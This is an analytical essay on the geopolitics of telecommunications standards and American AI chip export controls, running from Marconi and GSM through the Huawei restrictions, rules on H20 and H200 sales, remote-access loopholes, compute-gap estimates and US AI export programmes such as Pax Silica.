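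The countries that Marconi excluded did not have a limited window for changing the rules. They failed to get an agreement in 1903, got most of one in 1906 and the rest in 1912. Their position improved because their own equipment was good enough and because the rule they wanted was useful to almost everyone. The Marconi company survived losing the fight over access, and in 1912 it still supplied the operators on many large liners. But in 1919 the American government did not want to leave its radio communications under British control, so it encouraged General Electric to buy Marconi's American business, which became the Radio Corporation of America.

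### How engineers agree on a mobile standard

Mobile companies now settle such questions before they build anything. Since 1998 they have done most of this work in 3GPP, a partnership of standards bodies from Europe, the United States, China, Japan and South Korea, which India later joined. A company that wants the standard to include its method submits a proposal to the working group for that part of the network. Engineers from competing companies compare the proposals, often with simulations, and look for a version that everyone can accept. If they can't agree, they can vote, and a proposal needs 71 per cent of the vote to pass. 3GPP publishes the results in numbered releases, which manufacturers follow when they build equipment. It completed Release 15, the first full 5G standard, in June 2018.

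The result is often a compromise. In late 2016 a working group of engineers had to choose how 5G phones would correct errors in the signals they received. Huawei, the Chinese equipment maker, promoted a method called polar codes, while Qualcomm, an American chip designer, and others preferred one called LDPC. The group chose LDPC for the channels that carry users' data and polar codes for those that carry control signals.

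A patent is essential to a standard if nobody can follow the standard without using the invention. Owners of such patents normally promise to license them to anyone on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. The promise is meant to prevent a refusal like Marconi's, but owners can still earn a great deal from licence fees. In 2021 Huawei said it would charge at most $2.50 for each 5G phone, which is 0.5% of the price of a $500 phone.

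### GSM and China's own 3G

Europe's first mobile networks, in the 1980s, used several incompatible systems, so a phone from one country often did not work in another. In 1982 European telecommunications authorities set up a group to design a common digital system, later called GSM. Operators from 13 countries agreed in 1987 to introduce it, and the European Community reserved the same radio frequencies for it in every member state. The first GSM network opened in Finland in 1991.

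GSM spread because Europe made it easy to adopt. Manufacturers could count on a large market before they built anything, which lowered prices. Operators elsewhere could buy from several competing suppliers, and each new network gave existing customers another place to use their phones. The United States let operators choose their own technology, and the country ended up with several systems. By 2004 GSM had more than a billion users. European companies such as Ericsson and Nokia gained most, though the American company Motorola also held many of the essential patents.

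Success with GSM did not determine who would benefit from the next generation of standards, 3G. The main 3G systems, including the one that most European companies backed, all used a way of sharing radio frequencies that Qualcomm had pioneered commercially, so European manufacturers had to pay to license its patents. But operators could keep much of their GSM core network when they moved to 3G, which helped Ericsson and Nokia keep their customers.

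| Generation | First commercial service | What operators could choose |
|---|---|---|
| 1G | 1979, Japan | Several incompatible analogue systems |
| 2G | 1991, Finland | GSM, or rival American and Japanese systems |
| 3G | 2001, Japan | Two main systems, plus China's own |
| 4G | 2009, Norway and Sweden | LTE, after a rival called WiMAX faded |
| 5G | 2019, South Korea and the United States | One shared standard |

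To pay fewer foreign royalties, China developed its own 3G system, TD-SCDMA, through the state-owned company Datang and Germany's Siemens. The ITU accepted it as one of several 3G standards in 2000. The Chinese government then held back all 3G licences until January 2009, more than seven years after the first 3G service began in Japan, and assigned TD-SCDMA to the country's largest operator, China Mobile. Hundreds of millions of Chinese customers were enough to keep the system going at home. Hardly any operators abroad wanted it, because they already had 3G equipment and a wide choice of phones, and the first 4G networks were about to open.

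China got a second chance within a few years, when a 4G variant that China Mobile favoured became part of the common LTE standard. Operators in India, Japan and the United States used it too. By then private companies mattered more than Datang. *The Digital Silk Road and China's Influence on Standard Setting* (2023) finds that private Chinese firms, more than state-owned ones, have become the main force behind the country's influence on standards. LeidenAsiaCentre's *China's Role in Digital Standards for Emerging Technologies* (2021) adds that Beijing uses the Digital Silk Road, its programme of technology projects abroad, to create markets for products built to Chinese standards. Even so, China gained more from contributing to common standards than from having its own.

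### The restrictions on Huawei

By the early 2020s Huawei had declared about 15 per cent of the world's 5G patent families, more than any other company. Such counts overstate how many essential patents companies own, because each company declares its own and many turn out not to be essential. Huawei was stronger in telecommunications equipment, with nearly 30 per cent of worldwide sales, about as much as Ericsson and Nokia combined.

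Several governments feared that Beijing could order Huawei to spy on their networks or shut them down. Huawei denied that it would do either.

| Date | Government | Restriction | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2018 | Australia | Excluded Huawei and the smaller Chinese company ZTE from 5G | The operator TPG gave up a new network after spending about A$100 million |
| August 2018 | United States | Passed a law to stop federal agencies buying from either company | No comparable estimate |
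| May 2019 | United States | Required a licence to supply Huawei with American technology | Lost sales for American suppliers |
| January 2020 | Britain | Limited Huawei to 35 per cent of the less sensitive parts of 5G networks | BT expected to spend about £500 million |
| March 2020 | United States | Passed a law to remove Chinese equipment from small carriers' networks | About $5 billion |
| July 2020 | Britain | Banned purchases of Huawei 5G equipment from the end of 2020 and ordered its removal by 2027 | Up to £2 billion, and a delay of two to three years |

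Britain changed course within six months because new American restrictions would have forced Huawei to use chips that British security officials could not vouch for. Congress at first provided only $1.9 billion for small American carriers and did not add the remaining $3 billion or so until December 2024.

### Did the United States "lose 5G"?

The idea that the United States lost 5G through its own mistakes may well be true of equipment sales, but it describes the 5G standard poorly. People who say the country lost 5G usually mean that it noticed China's progress too late. CSIS's *Techno-Authoritarianism*, testimony from a Washington think tank, argues that American mistakes helped Chinese telecommunications companies rise.

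The United States and China use the same 5G standard. American companies helped to write it, Qualcomm earns money from it, and American operators opened some of the first networks in April 2019, about seven months before China did. China then built far more 5G infrastructure, with over four million base stations by the end of 2024. American operators had to wait for some of the most useful radio frequencies because the government did not finish auctioning them until early 2021. An earlier auction would have helped, but the delay had nothing to do with who set the standard.

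The United States had lost its large makers of mobile network equipment well before 5G. Lucent merged with the French company Alcatel in 2006, and Motorola sold most of its network business to Nokia Siemens Networks in 2011. If there was a window for keeping an American supplier, it closed in those years. By 2018 the US government could only ask its allies to buy from Ericsson, Nokia or South Korea's Samsung instead of Huawei.

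Acting late raised the cost of replacing Huawei. BT had been buying from the company since 2005, and early 5G equipment had to work closely with existing 4G equipment, so operators that changed supplier often had to replace both. But £2 billion is about £30 per person in Britain, which a rich country can afford if it thinks its security is at stake. Many poorer countries would not or could not pay, and kept buying from Huawei. The company's worldwide market share was still about 30 per cent in 2024, partly because of its sales in China.

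The American restrictions also hampered American companies' work on standards. Some were unsure whether they could legally discuss technology with Huawei's engineers, so they held back in meetings. In June 2020 the Commerce Department changed its rules so that American companies could take part without a licence. Baark (2022) warned in *China's International Technology Standards Strategy and the Digital Silk Road* of a split between an American-led group and a Chinese one, each with its own standards and networks. In mobile telephony, the two groups have so far split over suppliers but still use the same standard.

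### Do networks carry political values?

Some critics of China's role in setting standards worry more about political freedom than about market share. AEI, an American think tank, reports that by 2021 China held over 30 per cent of the leadership positions in the ITU's technical committees, while the United States held less than 8 per cent. AEI considers this part of a strategy to build authoritarian values into technology worldwide.

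Mueller and Yoo (2023), in *Crouching Tiger, Hidden Agenda*, examine the best-known example. In 2019 Huawei proposed that the ITU develop "New IP", a replacement for the basic rules by which computers exchange data on the internet. The *Financial Times* reported that it would include tracking and a command to cut off communications. Mueller and Yoo doubt that China needed New IP for control, since it already censors its internet effectively by other means, such as licensing and real-name registration. They find a commercial motive equally plausible. The proposal failed because several member states objected, so China's many leadership positions did not give it control of the outcome.

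They also doubt that importing infrastructure changes a country's politics. In a passage that Ding quotes in ChinAI, they compare the fear that it does to the old American belief that the internet would spread democracy. The existing internet did not free China, Russia or Iran, they argue, so a Chinese-style one should not make governments more repressive unless those governments already lean that way. Chinese equipment could still make repression easier for governments that already want it. Their argument also does not weaken the case for excluding Huawei, because espionage and sabotage do not depend on political values.

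The argument is weaker for AI models than for networks. A 5G base station carries a newspaper and a government notice in the same way, whereas a chatbot composes its answers, and its developer can train it to avoid some subjects or favour a particular view. This might influence users in a free country without their noticing. They can also switch models more easily than an operator can replace base stations, and others can retrain an open-weight model, as Perplexity did with DeepSeek's R1.

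### How far the comparison holds for AI

AI models largely do not have to work together, unlike phone networks, which must do so before their customers can call each other. A Kenyan bank that uses a Chinese model can still exchange documents with an auditor that uses an American one. An AI developer that refused to deal with its rivals' customers would therefore have much less power over them than Marconi had over shipowners. This may change as companies let AI agents negotiate and pay on their behalf, because agents from different developers will need common ways to identify themselves and exchange instructions. An early, open standard for this could spread as GSM did.

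Competition reopened with each new mobile generation, about every ten years, and countries that had done badly in one generation could do well in the next. AI developers release better models every few months, so a lead in model sales alone should be easier to overturn. Data centres and chip software are likely to last longer, much as GSM core networks outlasted the change to 3G.

Marconi's failure is a warning to any country that withholds access to stay ahead, but American chip controls differ from his policy in two ways. Marconi shut out customers from almost every major power, giving them a common grievance, while the strictest American controls fall mainly on China. Marconi's rivals could also already make equipment about as good as his, whereas Chinese chipmakers cannot yet make comparable chips. The two cases would be more alike if Washington put tight conditions on chip sales to many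 other countries, or if Chinese chips became good enough for most buyers.

The timetable is harder to apply to AI. Governments took nine years, from 1903 to 1912, to agree that all ships must accept each other's messages, and GSM took nine years from the first committee to the first network. An AI standard begun now and developed at that speed would be ready at the end of 2035, about five years after the date by which Patel expects AI to match the best experts in every field.

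## American controls on AI chips, 2022 to 2026

The United States could restrict chip sales to China much faster than any committee could agree on a standard, because it did not need China's consent. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said staying a couple of generations ahead in key technologies was no longer enough and the country had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". The first rules came out three weeks later. No state has made a larger attempt to set a condition of AI competition, though Washington has since both tightened and loosened the rules.

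### Four chokepoints

Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the AI chips on the market. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures nearly all the advanced ones. The machines that print the finest circuit patterns on chips use extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes them. The Dutch government has never let ASML sell one to China. The best AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and supply it with data. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make almost all of it.

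China's equivalents are weaker. Huawei designs AI chips, and SMIC manufactures them on older lithography machines, which must print the finest layers in several passes. This takes longer and spoils more chips. Epoch AI puts SMIC's best process at 113 million transistors per square millimetre, about half the density of the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its newest chips. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, started producing high-bandwidth memory in quantity only in 2026.

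The United States dominates only the first of these stages, design, so it depends on other countries for the rest. It claims authority over many foreign goods because their makers use American technology or software. It has also worked with the Netherlands and Japan since 2022 to keep advanced chipmaking equipment from China, according to American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips*.

### The rules of 2022, 2023 and 2024

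The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs American export controls, issued the first rules on 7 October 2022. They required a licence, which the bureau would normally refuse, to sell China any chip that combined high processing power with a fast connection to other chips. They also restricted equipment for Chinese factories that made advanced chips, and forbade Americans to help those factories without a licence.

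Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips exceeded both limits. The company soon sold versions with slower connections in China, the A800 and H800. The H800 kept all the H100's processing power for AI, and DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed this gap. The new test left out connections and used a score called total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. An H100 can do about 1,980 trillion operations a second on eight-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800. Data-centre chips that scored 4,800 or more needed a licence, as did some lower-scoring chips with high performance for their area. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on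 Advanced Chips* explains that the rule also covered sales anywhere in the world to companies headquartered in China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) repeated this point in May 2026.

Nvidia then designed the H20, which scored just under 2,400. It was slow at training, but its memory was faster than the H100's, which made it good at running trained models.

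The third round, in December 2024, targeted high-bandwidth memory. Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) describes new licence requirements for this memory and for chipmaking equipment, and 140 additions to the list of organisations that need special permission to receive American goods. The bureau set the threshold low enough to cover every type of high-bandwidth memory then in production, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025). But Huawei had already stockpiled a lot of Samsung's memory, which Epoch AI expects to run out only in 2026. The restriction may therefore not have its full effect until 2027.

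### Selling the H20 and the H200

The Trump administration changed the limits three times in nine months.

| Period | Best Nvidia AI chip China could legally buy | Score | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 to October 2023 | H800 | 15,800 | No licence |
| October 2023 to April 2025 | H20 | 2,400 | No licence |
| April to July 2025 | Nothing as good as the H20 | – | Licence needed for the H20 |
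| July 2025 to January 2026 | H20 | 2,400 | Licence, and later 15 per cent of revenue for the US government |
| From January 2026 | H200 | 15,800 | Licence, 25 per cent tariff and a limit on numbers |

The April 2025 restriction cost Nvidia about $4.5 billion in unsold stock and cancelled orders. In July the administration promised licences after all. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, tied the change to a deal over the rare-earth magnets that American factories buy from China. This counts against the view that chips will give Washington leverage over AI governance, because Washington used the leverage to get magnets. It also showed that China controls supplies that American factories need.

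In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a version of the H100 with better memory. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* put this into effect in January 2026 by replacing a presumption of denial with case-by-case review of licence applications. According to the law firm Pillsbury, an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips, and buyers must prevent unauthorised people from using them remotely. The seller must also certify that the exports will not delay American orders, according to the text in the Federal Register (2026).

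Shipments of each product to China may not exceed half of what American customers have received. The think tank CNAS (2026) estimated that Nvidia had sold two million H200s, about 85 per cent of them in the United States, so China could buy up to 850,000. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* calculated that exports at the limit would raise China's total processing power in 2026 by more than 250 per cent over what it would otherwise have been. That may be too high, because Epoch AI has since estimated Huawei's 2026 output as equal to 880,000 H100s. An H200 has the same processing score as an H100, so on that estimate 850,000 H200s would roughly double China's 2026 supply.

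Reuters reported on 19 November 2026 that, according to a House committee, the administration had approved sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China in six months. Not all of these chips will necessarily be delivered, and some may be weaker than the H200. But if most were H200s, the licences covered about as much computing power as Huawei will produce in all of 2026.

### Smuggled and rented chips

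Some Chinese companies got restricted chips without a licence. Anthropic lists the main allegations: federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China, and American officials and news reports say that DeepSeek trained its latest model on banned chips. Nobody knows how many chips have entered China this way, and court cases are a poor guide to the total.

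Renting chips was easier because it was legal. The bureau decided in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and it confirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), from the law firm Wiley. A Chinese company could therefore use chips in Malaysia that it could not have bought. Anthropic cites a *Financial Times* report that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their flagship models this way in Southeast Asia.

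Megaspeed, a Singapore company, built a business on such rentals, and investigators suspect that it also diverted chips into China. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Megaspeed's deals with Nvidia totaled $12 billion. The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024. Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). The rule that would have restricted Megaspeed's rental business came more than a year later.

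The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply advanced AI chips to any data centre in the world if the supplier knows that the centre will provide a "significant" amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo. It is an interim final rule, so it took effect when the government published it on 19 November 2026, three days after releasing the text, while the public could still comment. A data centre that takes on such customers later also needs a licence. Data centres that already had such customers must obtain one by 17 February 2027 or risk losing access to future exports.

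Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as a combined processing score of 12 million, in one data centre or several working as one. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s. That is small compared with leading American data centres in 2026, which have hundreds of thousands of such chips, but it is not negligible. Training DeepSeek's V3 took about 2.8 million hours of chip time, which 760 chips could supply in five months. The rule exempts systems that recommend products or videos, so Chinese shopping and social media companies can keep running those systems in foreign data centres.

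A second part of the rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with an American headquarters or parent company are exempt if the seller reports the shipments. The rule also makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to use factories such as TSMC's. It formally repeals the Biden administration's worldwide licensing scheme of January 2025, which nobody had enforced.

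The rule's effect will depend on licensing, because the bureau will consider applications from data centres case by case and the administration is divided. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, although the Commerce Department normally drafts such rules. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* reports that McGuire, a former State Department official, took this as proof that Commerce had resisted to the end. Trump suggested that Lutnick may have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid damaging relations with China. A government that wants both a lasting lead and a good summit will sometimes have to choose between them, and chip controls are among the easiest concessions to make.

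### How large is the compute gap?

Anthropic's figures for Huawei match those in the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*. The paper assumed that Huawei would make 800,000 AI chips in 2025, two million in 2026 and four million in 2027. The total computing power of Huawei's chips would then be 5 per cent of Nvidia's in 2025, 4 per cent in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. The percentage falls even though Huawei's production at least doubles each year, because Nvidia would sell more chips and improve them faster.

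The council called these assumptions very aggressive, since 800,000 was double the highest public estimate for 2025. Epoch AI has since concluded that Huawei did make about 800,000. American analysts in the 1940s similarly underestimated what the Soviet Union could produce with poor ore. The council's conclusion still holds, however. For 2026, Epoch AI expects 1.5 million chips from Huawei and 5.9 million from Nvidia. Nvidia's chips are so much more powerful that Huawei's share of computing power would be below 4 per cent, or at most 6 per cent at the top of the uncertainty range. David Feith, at the Hudson Institute, cites a lower estimate from the Institute for Progress, which puts Huawei at 1 to 2 per cent of American production in 2026.

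Memory is the main constraint on Huawei's output. Epoch AI thinks that if Huawei could use only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output might stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. By then Nvidia would have about 11 times as much usable memory and get nine times as much computing from each gigabyte, or about 100 times as much computing in total. Even with smuggled memory equal to ten times China's 2028 production, Huawei's output would reach only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's.

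Chinese developers also use American chips, so the number of chips a country produces differs from the number its companies can use. The elevenfold American advantage that Anthropic cites refers to what companies can use. It assumes the tighter controls that Anthropic wants, so it is not evidence of what the existing rules have achieved. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) already put the American advantage at roughly ten times in May 2025. If the two estimates are comparable, tighter controls would do more to preserve the ratio than to increase it.

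RAND also expected Chinese models to match American ones in 2025, but the best Chinese models were still about eight months behind in American government tests in 2026. AEI's *AI Competition with China Continues to Heat Up*, however, reports that researchers at Stanford find China rapidly closing the gap. Both findings may be right, because differences in scores shrink as models approach the top of a test, even if Chinese models still take just as long to catch up.

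By a rough calculation, Chinese developers use other means to make up about ten months of the lag that their shortage of compute would cause. The compute used in the largest training runs has grown four- to fivefold a year. At that rate, a country with a tenth of the compute would be about a year and a half behind if only compute mattered, but China is about eight months behind. Better methods, published research, distillation and rented chips missing from the estimates could explain the difference. The calculation also gives some support to Anthropic's forecast of a 12 to 24 month lead. But reaching that lead would require cutting off nearly all of these other sources, and export rules can't stop Chinese engineers from developing better methods.

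Chinese developers say that chips hold them back. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem had never been money but the embargo on advanced chips. Anthropic quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who called the effect of getting restricted American chips "huge, really huge". Both these developers and the Chinese officials who call the controls futile have an interest in looser controls, but the developers' complaints of a shortage are telling because they have to train the models.

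Money matters too, despite what Liang says. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* compares Alibaba's plan to invest $53 billion over three years with the $650 billion that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend in 2026 alone. Without the controls, Chinese companies would still have had much less compute than American ones, so the controls did not cause the whole gap.

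### The quarrel over distillation

On 8 September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using it to build competing products. In talks that July, Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique.

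The two sides also disagree about how much using American models to train Chinese ones has helped China narrow the gap. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) quotes an unnamed American official who said that Washington considers it the main reason. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Anthropic cites a former ByteDance researcher who said that Chinese laboratories use it as a shortcut to avoid building their own sources of training data. That account is consistent with either view.

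If the American official is right, the eight-month lead is safer than it looks, because a developer that relies mainly on copying cannot easily overtake the model it copies. The lead would also be hard to lengthen through chip controls alone. A committee of the House of Representatives has unanimously approved a bill against distillation, and in 2026 the administration restricted foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models. If such measures prevent distillation and Chinese models are still only eight months behind a year or two later, distillation was probably not the main reason they had stayed so close.

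### Do the controls hasten the end of the lead?

Chip controls give Chinese companies a reason to buy Huawei chips they might otherwise have avoided, and revenue and complaints from those customers help Huawei improve. If China learns to make good chips sooner as a result, the controls will have shortened the American advantage they were meant to protect. As Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang made a version of this argument when he lobbied Trump to let American companies compete for Chinese customers. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* warned that the January 2025 licensing scheme could lead to a rival set of chips and software, with China leading open-source development.

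The Chinese government has organised itself to address the problem. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* describes how Ding Xuexiang, a vice-premier, oversees both the party's science commission and the group that directs money to technologies China cannot yet make. A national network launched in 2022 pools computing power across the country. In December 2025 Reuters reported that engineers in Shenzhen had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, which had not yet produced working chips. The government's target for working chips was 2028, and people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic, though such dates are hard to judge from outside.

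Anthropic replies that China's drive for self-sufficiency began long before the controls. Beijing set up its national chip fund in 2014 and announced the Made in China 2025 programme the following year. Selling chips to China does not seem to weaken that drive. In August 2025, soon after Washington agreed to allow H20 sales to China again, Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying the chip. Anthropic adds that if American chips meet demand inside China, Huawei can export more of its own. The cloud executive who wanted American chips dismissed the idea that importing them would slow China's own efforts.

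These replies are good, but they support equipment controls better than chip controls. A ban on chips creates customers for Huawei, while a ban on lithography machines prevents SMIC from serving them. In the short run, equipment controls on their own have little of the drawback Huang described, but they give Chinese toolmakers the same kind of protected market that chip controls give Huawei.

The rest of the disagreement is about time. Suppose China would have four units of compute growing by 50 per cent a year without controls, and one unit growing by 100 per cent a year with them. The controls would leave it with less compute for almost five years and more after that. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real growth rates, but the example shows why people who expect transformative AI by 2028 tend to support the controls. Someone who shares Erdil's median estimate of 2040 for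 full automation has much more reason to worry about Huawei in 2035. For now the evidence favours the supporters, because Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030.

Washington can also correct a mistaken ban more easily than a mistaken sale. It can resume chip sales within months, as it did with the H20, but it cannot take back an H200 that is already in a Chinese data centre. However, resuming sales would not undo what Chinese engineers learned while they had to work without the chips.

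### The precedent of CoCom

The United States has run long-term controls of this kind before. In 1949 it and its European allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, to keep military and advanced industrial goods from the Soviet bloc. Japan joined later. CoCom met in Paris, had no founding treaty, and left each member to enforce the lists of controlled goods under its own laws. Any member could block another's request for an exception.

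CoCom lasted until 1994, far longer than the nuclear monopoly. The Soviet Union got round the embargo by spying, buying through intermediaries and copying IBM's computers, and in the 1980s a Toshiba subsidiary and a Norwegian company illegally sold it machines for making quieter submarine propellers. Soviet computing still stayed years behind, though central planning was at least as much to blame as the embargo. CoCom's members regularly relaxed the limits on computers as advanced machines became ordinary, so they repeatedly had to decide which goods were still worth withholding.

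Its attempt to treat China more harshly than the Soviet Union was less successful. The allies adopted a stricter list for China during the Korean War, but British exporters resented it, and in 1957 Britain on its own dropped the extra restrictions. Most other members soon did the same.

CoCom's successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, includes Russia and gives no member a veto over another's exports. Washington therefore had to persuade the Netherlands and Japan separately after October 2022, and their equipment rules took effect only in the summer and autumn of 2023. Chinese companies bought large numbers of lithography machines in the meantime. Some senators now want to compel both countries to match American restrictions on sales to Chinese chipmakers. That will be harder to justify after January 2026, because neither country had a vote when Trump decided to let Nvidia sell the H200 to China.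 Under CoCom, either could have blocked an American sale that undermined its own sacrifices.

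## Alliances and the export of AI systems

American export controls cost allied companies sales in China. In return, Washington can offer allies access to American AI, which it also offers to many countries that are not allies. These offers are based on a belief that whoever supplies the world's AI first will keep its customers, and some influence over their governments, even after a rival catches up.

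### From buying time to winning markets

The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, argued in May 2025 that export controls had given the United States time, because it did not expect China to make enough advanced chips for itself in 2025 or 2026. Once Chinese factories produced them in volume, however, Chinese companies could build data centres around the world, helped by their efficient methods and large home market. The revenue and data would then let them out-innovate American companies. The think tank therefore argued that Washington should use the time to win foreign customers for the whole American AI stack (chips, data centres, models and applications).

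The Foundation for American Innovation's *An Allied World on the American AI Stack* (2026) argued that companies would not export AI systems to strategically important countries without government help. Foreign buyers often cannot judge what AI will be worth to them. Exporters have trouble coordinating and financing projects, and they may prefer lucrative customers to strategically important ones. The think tank wanted the government to concentrate on treaty allies and on undecided countries in the Global South, using diplomacy, loans and organised groups of exporters.

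*Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, a study by the research firm Rhodium Group, cites an estimate that in April 2025 the United States had 75 per cent of the world's AI computing power and China had 15 per cent. American AI companies spent ten times as much on data centres as Chinese ones in 2025, up from five times in 2022 and 2023. Rhodium calls the United States the only country that can now supply AI computing abroad at scale, and it expects Chinese cloud companies to have little capacity to compete until 2030. That gives Washington about four years with little Chinese competition, or less if H200 sales to China free Huawei's chips for export, as Anthropic fears.

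It is less certain that the customers would stay. People who expect customers to stay often cite 5G, where American warnings about Huawei came too late because, as an article from Carnegie Mellon University puts it, "good enough" equipment was already in place. But 5G equipment had to work closely with the 4G equipment around it, and much of the AI stack is easier to replace piece by piece.

### What Washington has offered

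The United States has tried four arrangements since January 2025.

| Arrangement | What the partner gets | What it gives up | What holds it to the bargain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion rule (never enforced) | Free purchase for 18 allies, a quota for most others | Some control over security and customers, in return for more chips | Its need for further American licences |
| Gulf chip deals | Large numbers of chips | Some control over who uses them | American licences and monitoring |
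| American AI Exports Program | A ready-made American package | Chinese components in that package | Its contract with the sellers |
| Pax Silica | A part in joint projects and talks | Very little so far | No legal obligation |

The Biden administration issued the diffusion rule a week before it left office. Eighteen close allies could buy chips freely, while China, Russia and other adversaries remained cut off. Most other countries got a quota equivalent to about 50,000 H100s through the end of 2027, or double that if their government agreed to match American controls. Data-centre companies that met American security standards could buy more. The think tank liked this provision because it gave companies in middle-tier countries a reason to drop Chinese suppliers.

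In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would scrap the rule. It said the rule would burden American companies with paperwork and damage relations with dozens of countries by treating them as second-class. The second reason has some merit. Nine countries joined the United States in a declaration on AI supply chains in November 2026, and five of them (India, Israel, Qatar, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates) had been in the rule's middle tier.

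Washington now negotiates with such countries one at a time. In November 2025 it allowed G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Humain of Saudi Arabia each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. A year later it agreed to license up to 300,000 advanced chips for Qatar through 2028, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). (SI stands for "super intelligence", the administration's new official term for AI.) Qatar's national AI company may receive 100,000 of them, and the other 200,000 are for American-run data centres in Qatar. Operators must control physical and remote access to the chips and check who their customers are, and the Bureau of Industry and Security will monitor them.

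This is closer to the scrapped rule than it may seem. The rule would have let Qatar buy the equivalent of 100,000 H100s if it had signed an agreement with Washington, and approved American companies could have built data centres there without counting towards that quota. But the newest chips are much more powerful than the H100, so Qatar will probably get more computing power than the quota would have allowed.

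Washington's leverage over Qatar comes mainly from the chips it has not yet delivered. It can refuse to license the rest if Qatar breaks the conditions, and after 2028 it can withhold the next generation. This kind of leverage has already worked in the region. G42 began to remove Chinese equipment and sold its shares in Chinese companies before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024.

The Gulf deals fit poorly with the strategies supposed to justify them. Amodei proposed a coalition of democracies, but these partners are monarchies. The think tank wanted public money and diplomacy to reach countries the market would neglect, but the Gulf states can easily pay for chips themselves. The deals should at least worry Barnett less than many small sales would, because the chips go to a few large data centres.

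### A menu with no sales yet

The American AI Exports Program is closer to what the think tank proposed. Groups of companies offer foreign buyers packages covering the whole stack, from hardware to applications. The packages must exclude Chinese companies and technologies, according to Simpson Thacher's *U.S. Commerce Department Invites Proposals for American AI Exports Program* (2026). *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026) reports that 78 groups had applied by the end of June 2026, three times as many as officials expected, and that officials worried they had too few staff to carry out the work.

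In November the Commerce Department chose the first 33 packages, which American diplomats will offer abroad as a "menu". Stan (2026), in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*, explains that the packages that buyers choose will get faster export reviews, help from American officials with foreign governments, and priority for federal financing. Since 30 November, companies have also been able to apply for support for a single deal without offering the whole stack.

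Sixteen months passed between President Trump's order creating the programme and the first menu. That is a large part of the time before 2030, and the menu is only a list of offers. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) warned in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* that the programme could end up approving deals that companies would have pursued anyway. Salesforce, which is on the menu, says its technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries. Judging the programme requires knowing which sales happened because of it, above all in poorer countries where a Chinese company was also bidding.

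### Pax Silica

Pax Silica is a group of countries that want AI supply chains to depend less on China. The Hudson Institute's *Pax Silica* (2026) lists its first signatories in December 2025 as the United States, Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea. By the following summer, the group had 24 member countries, plus the European Union and Taiwan, according to Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*. Canada and Mexico had not joined.

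The Pax Silica members' declaration calls for joint investment, protection of sensitive technology and less dependence on suppliers that could use it to coerce members, according to Evertiq's *US launches Pax Silica initiative to secure global AI supply chains* (2026). In June 2026, 35 economies signed a separate statement that commits them to favour growth over strict regulation of AI, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). The June statement is an attempt to set a norm, and a government that changed its mind would face no penalty.

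In November ten countries, including the United States, signed a further declaration in San Francisco. It sets up five working groups and common definitions of the technology that members should protect, but Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) notes that it creates no treaty-like obligations.

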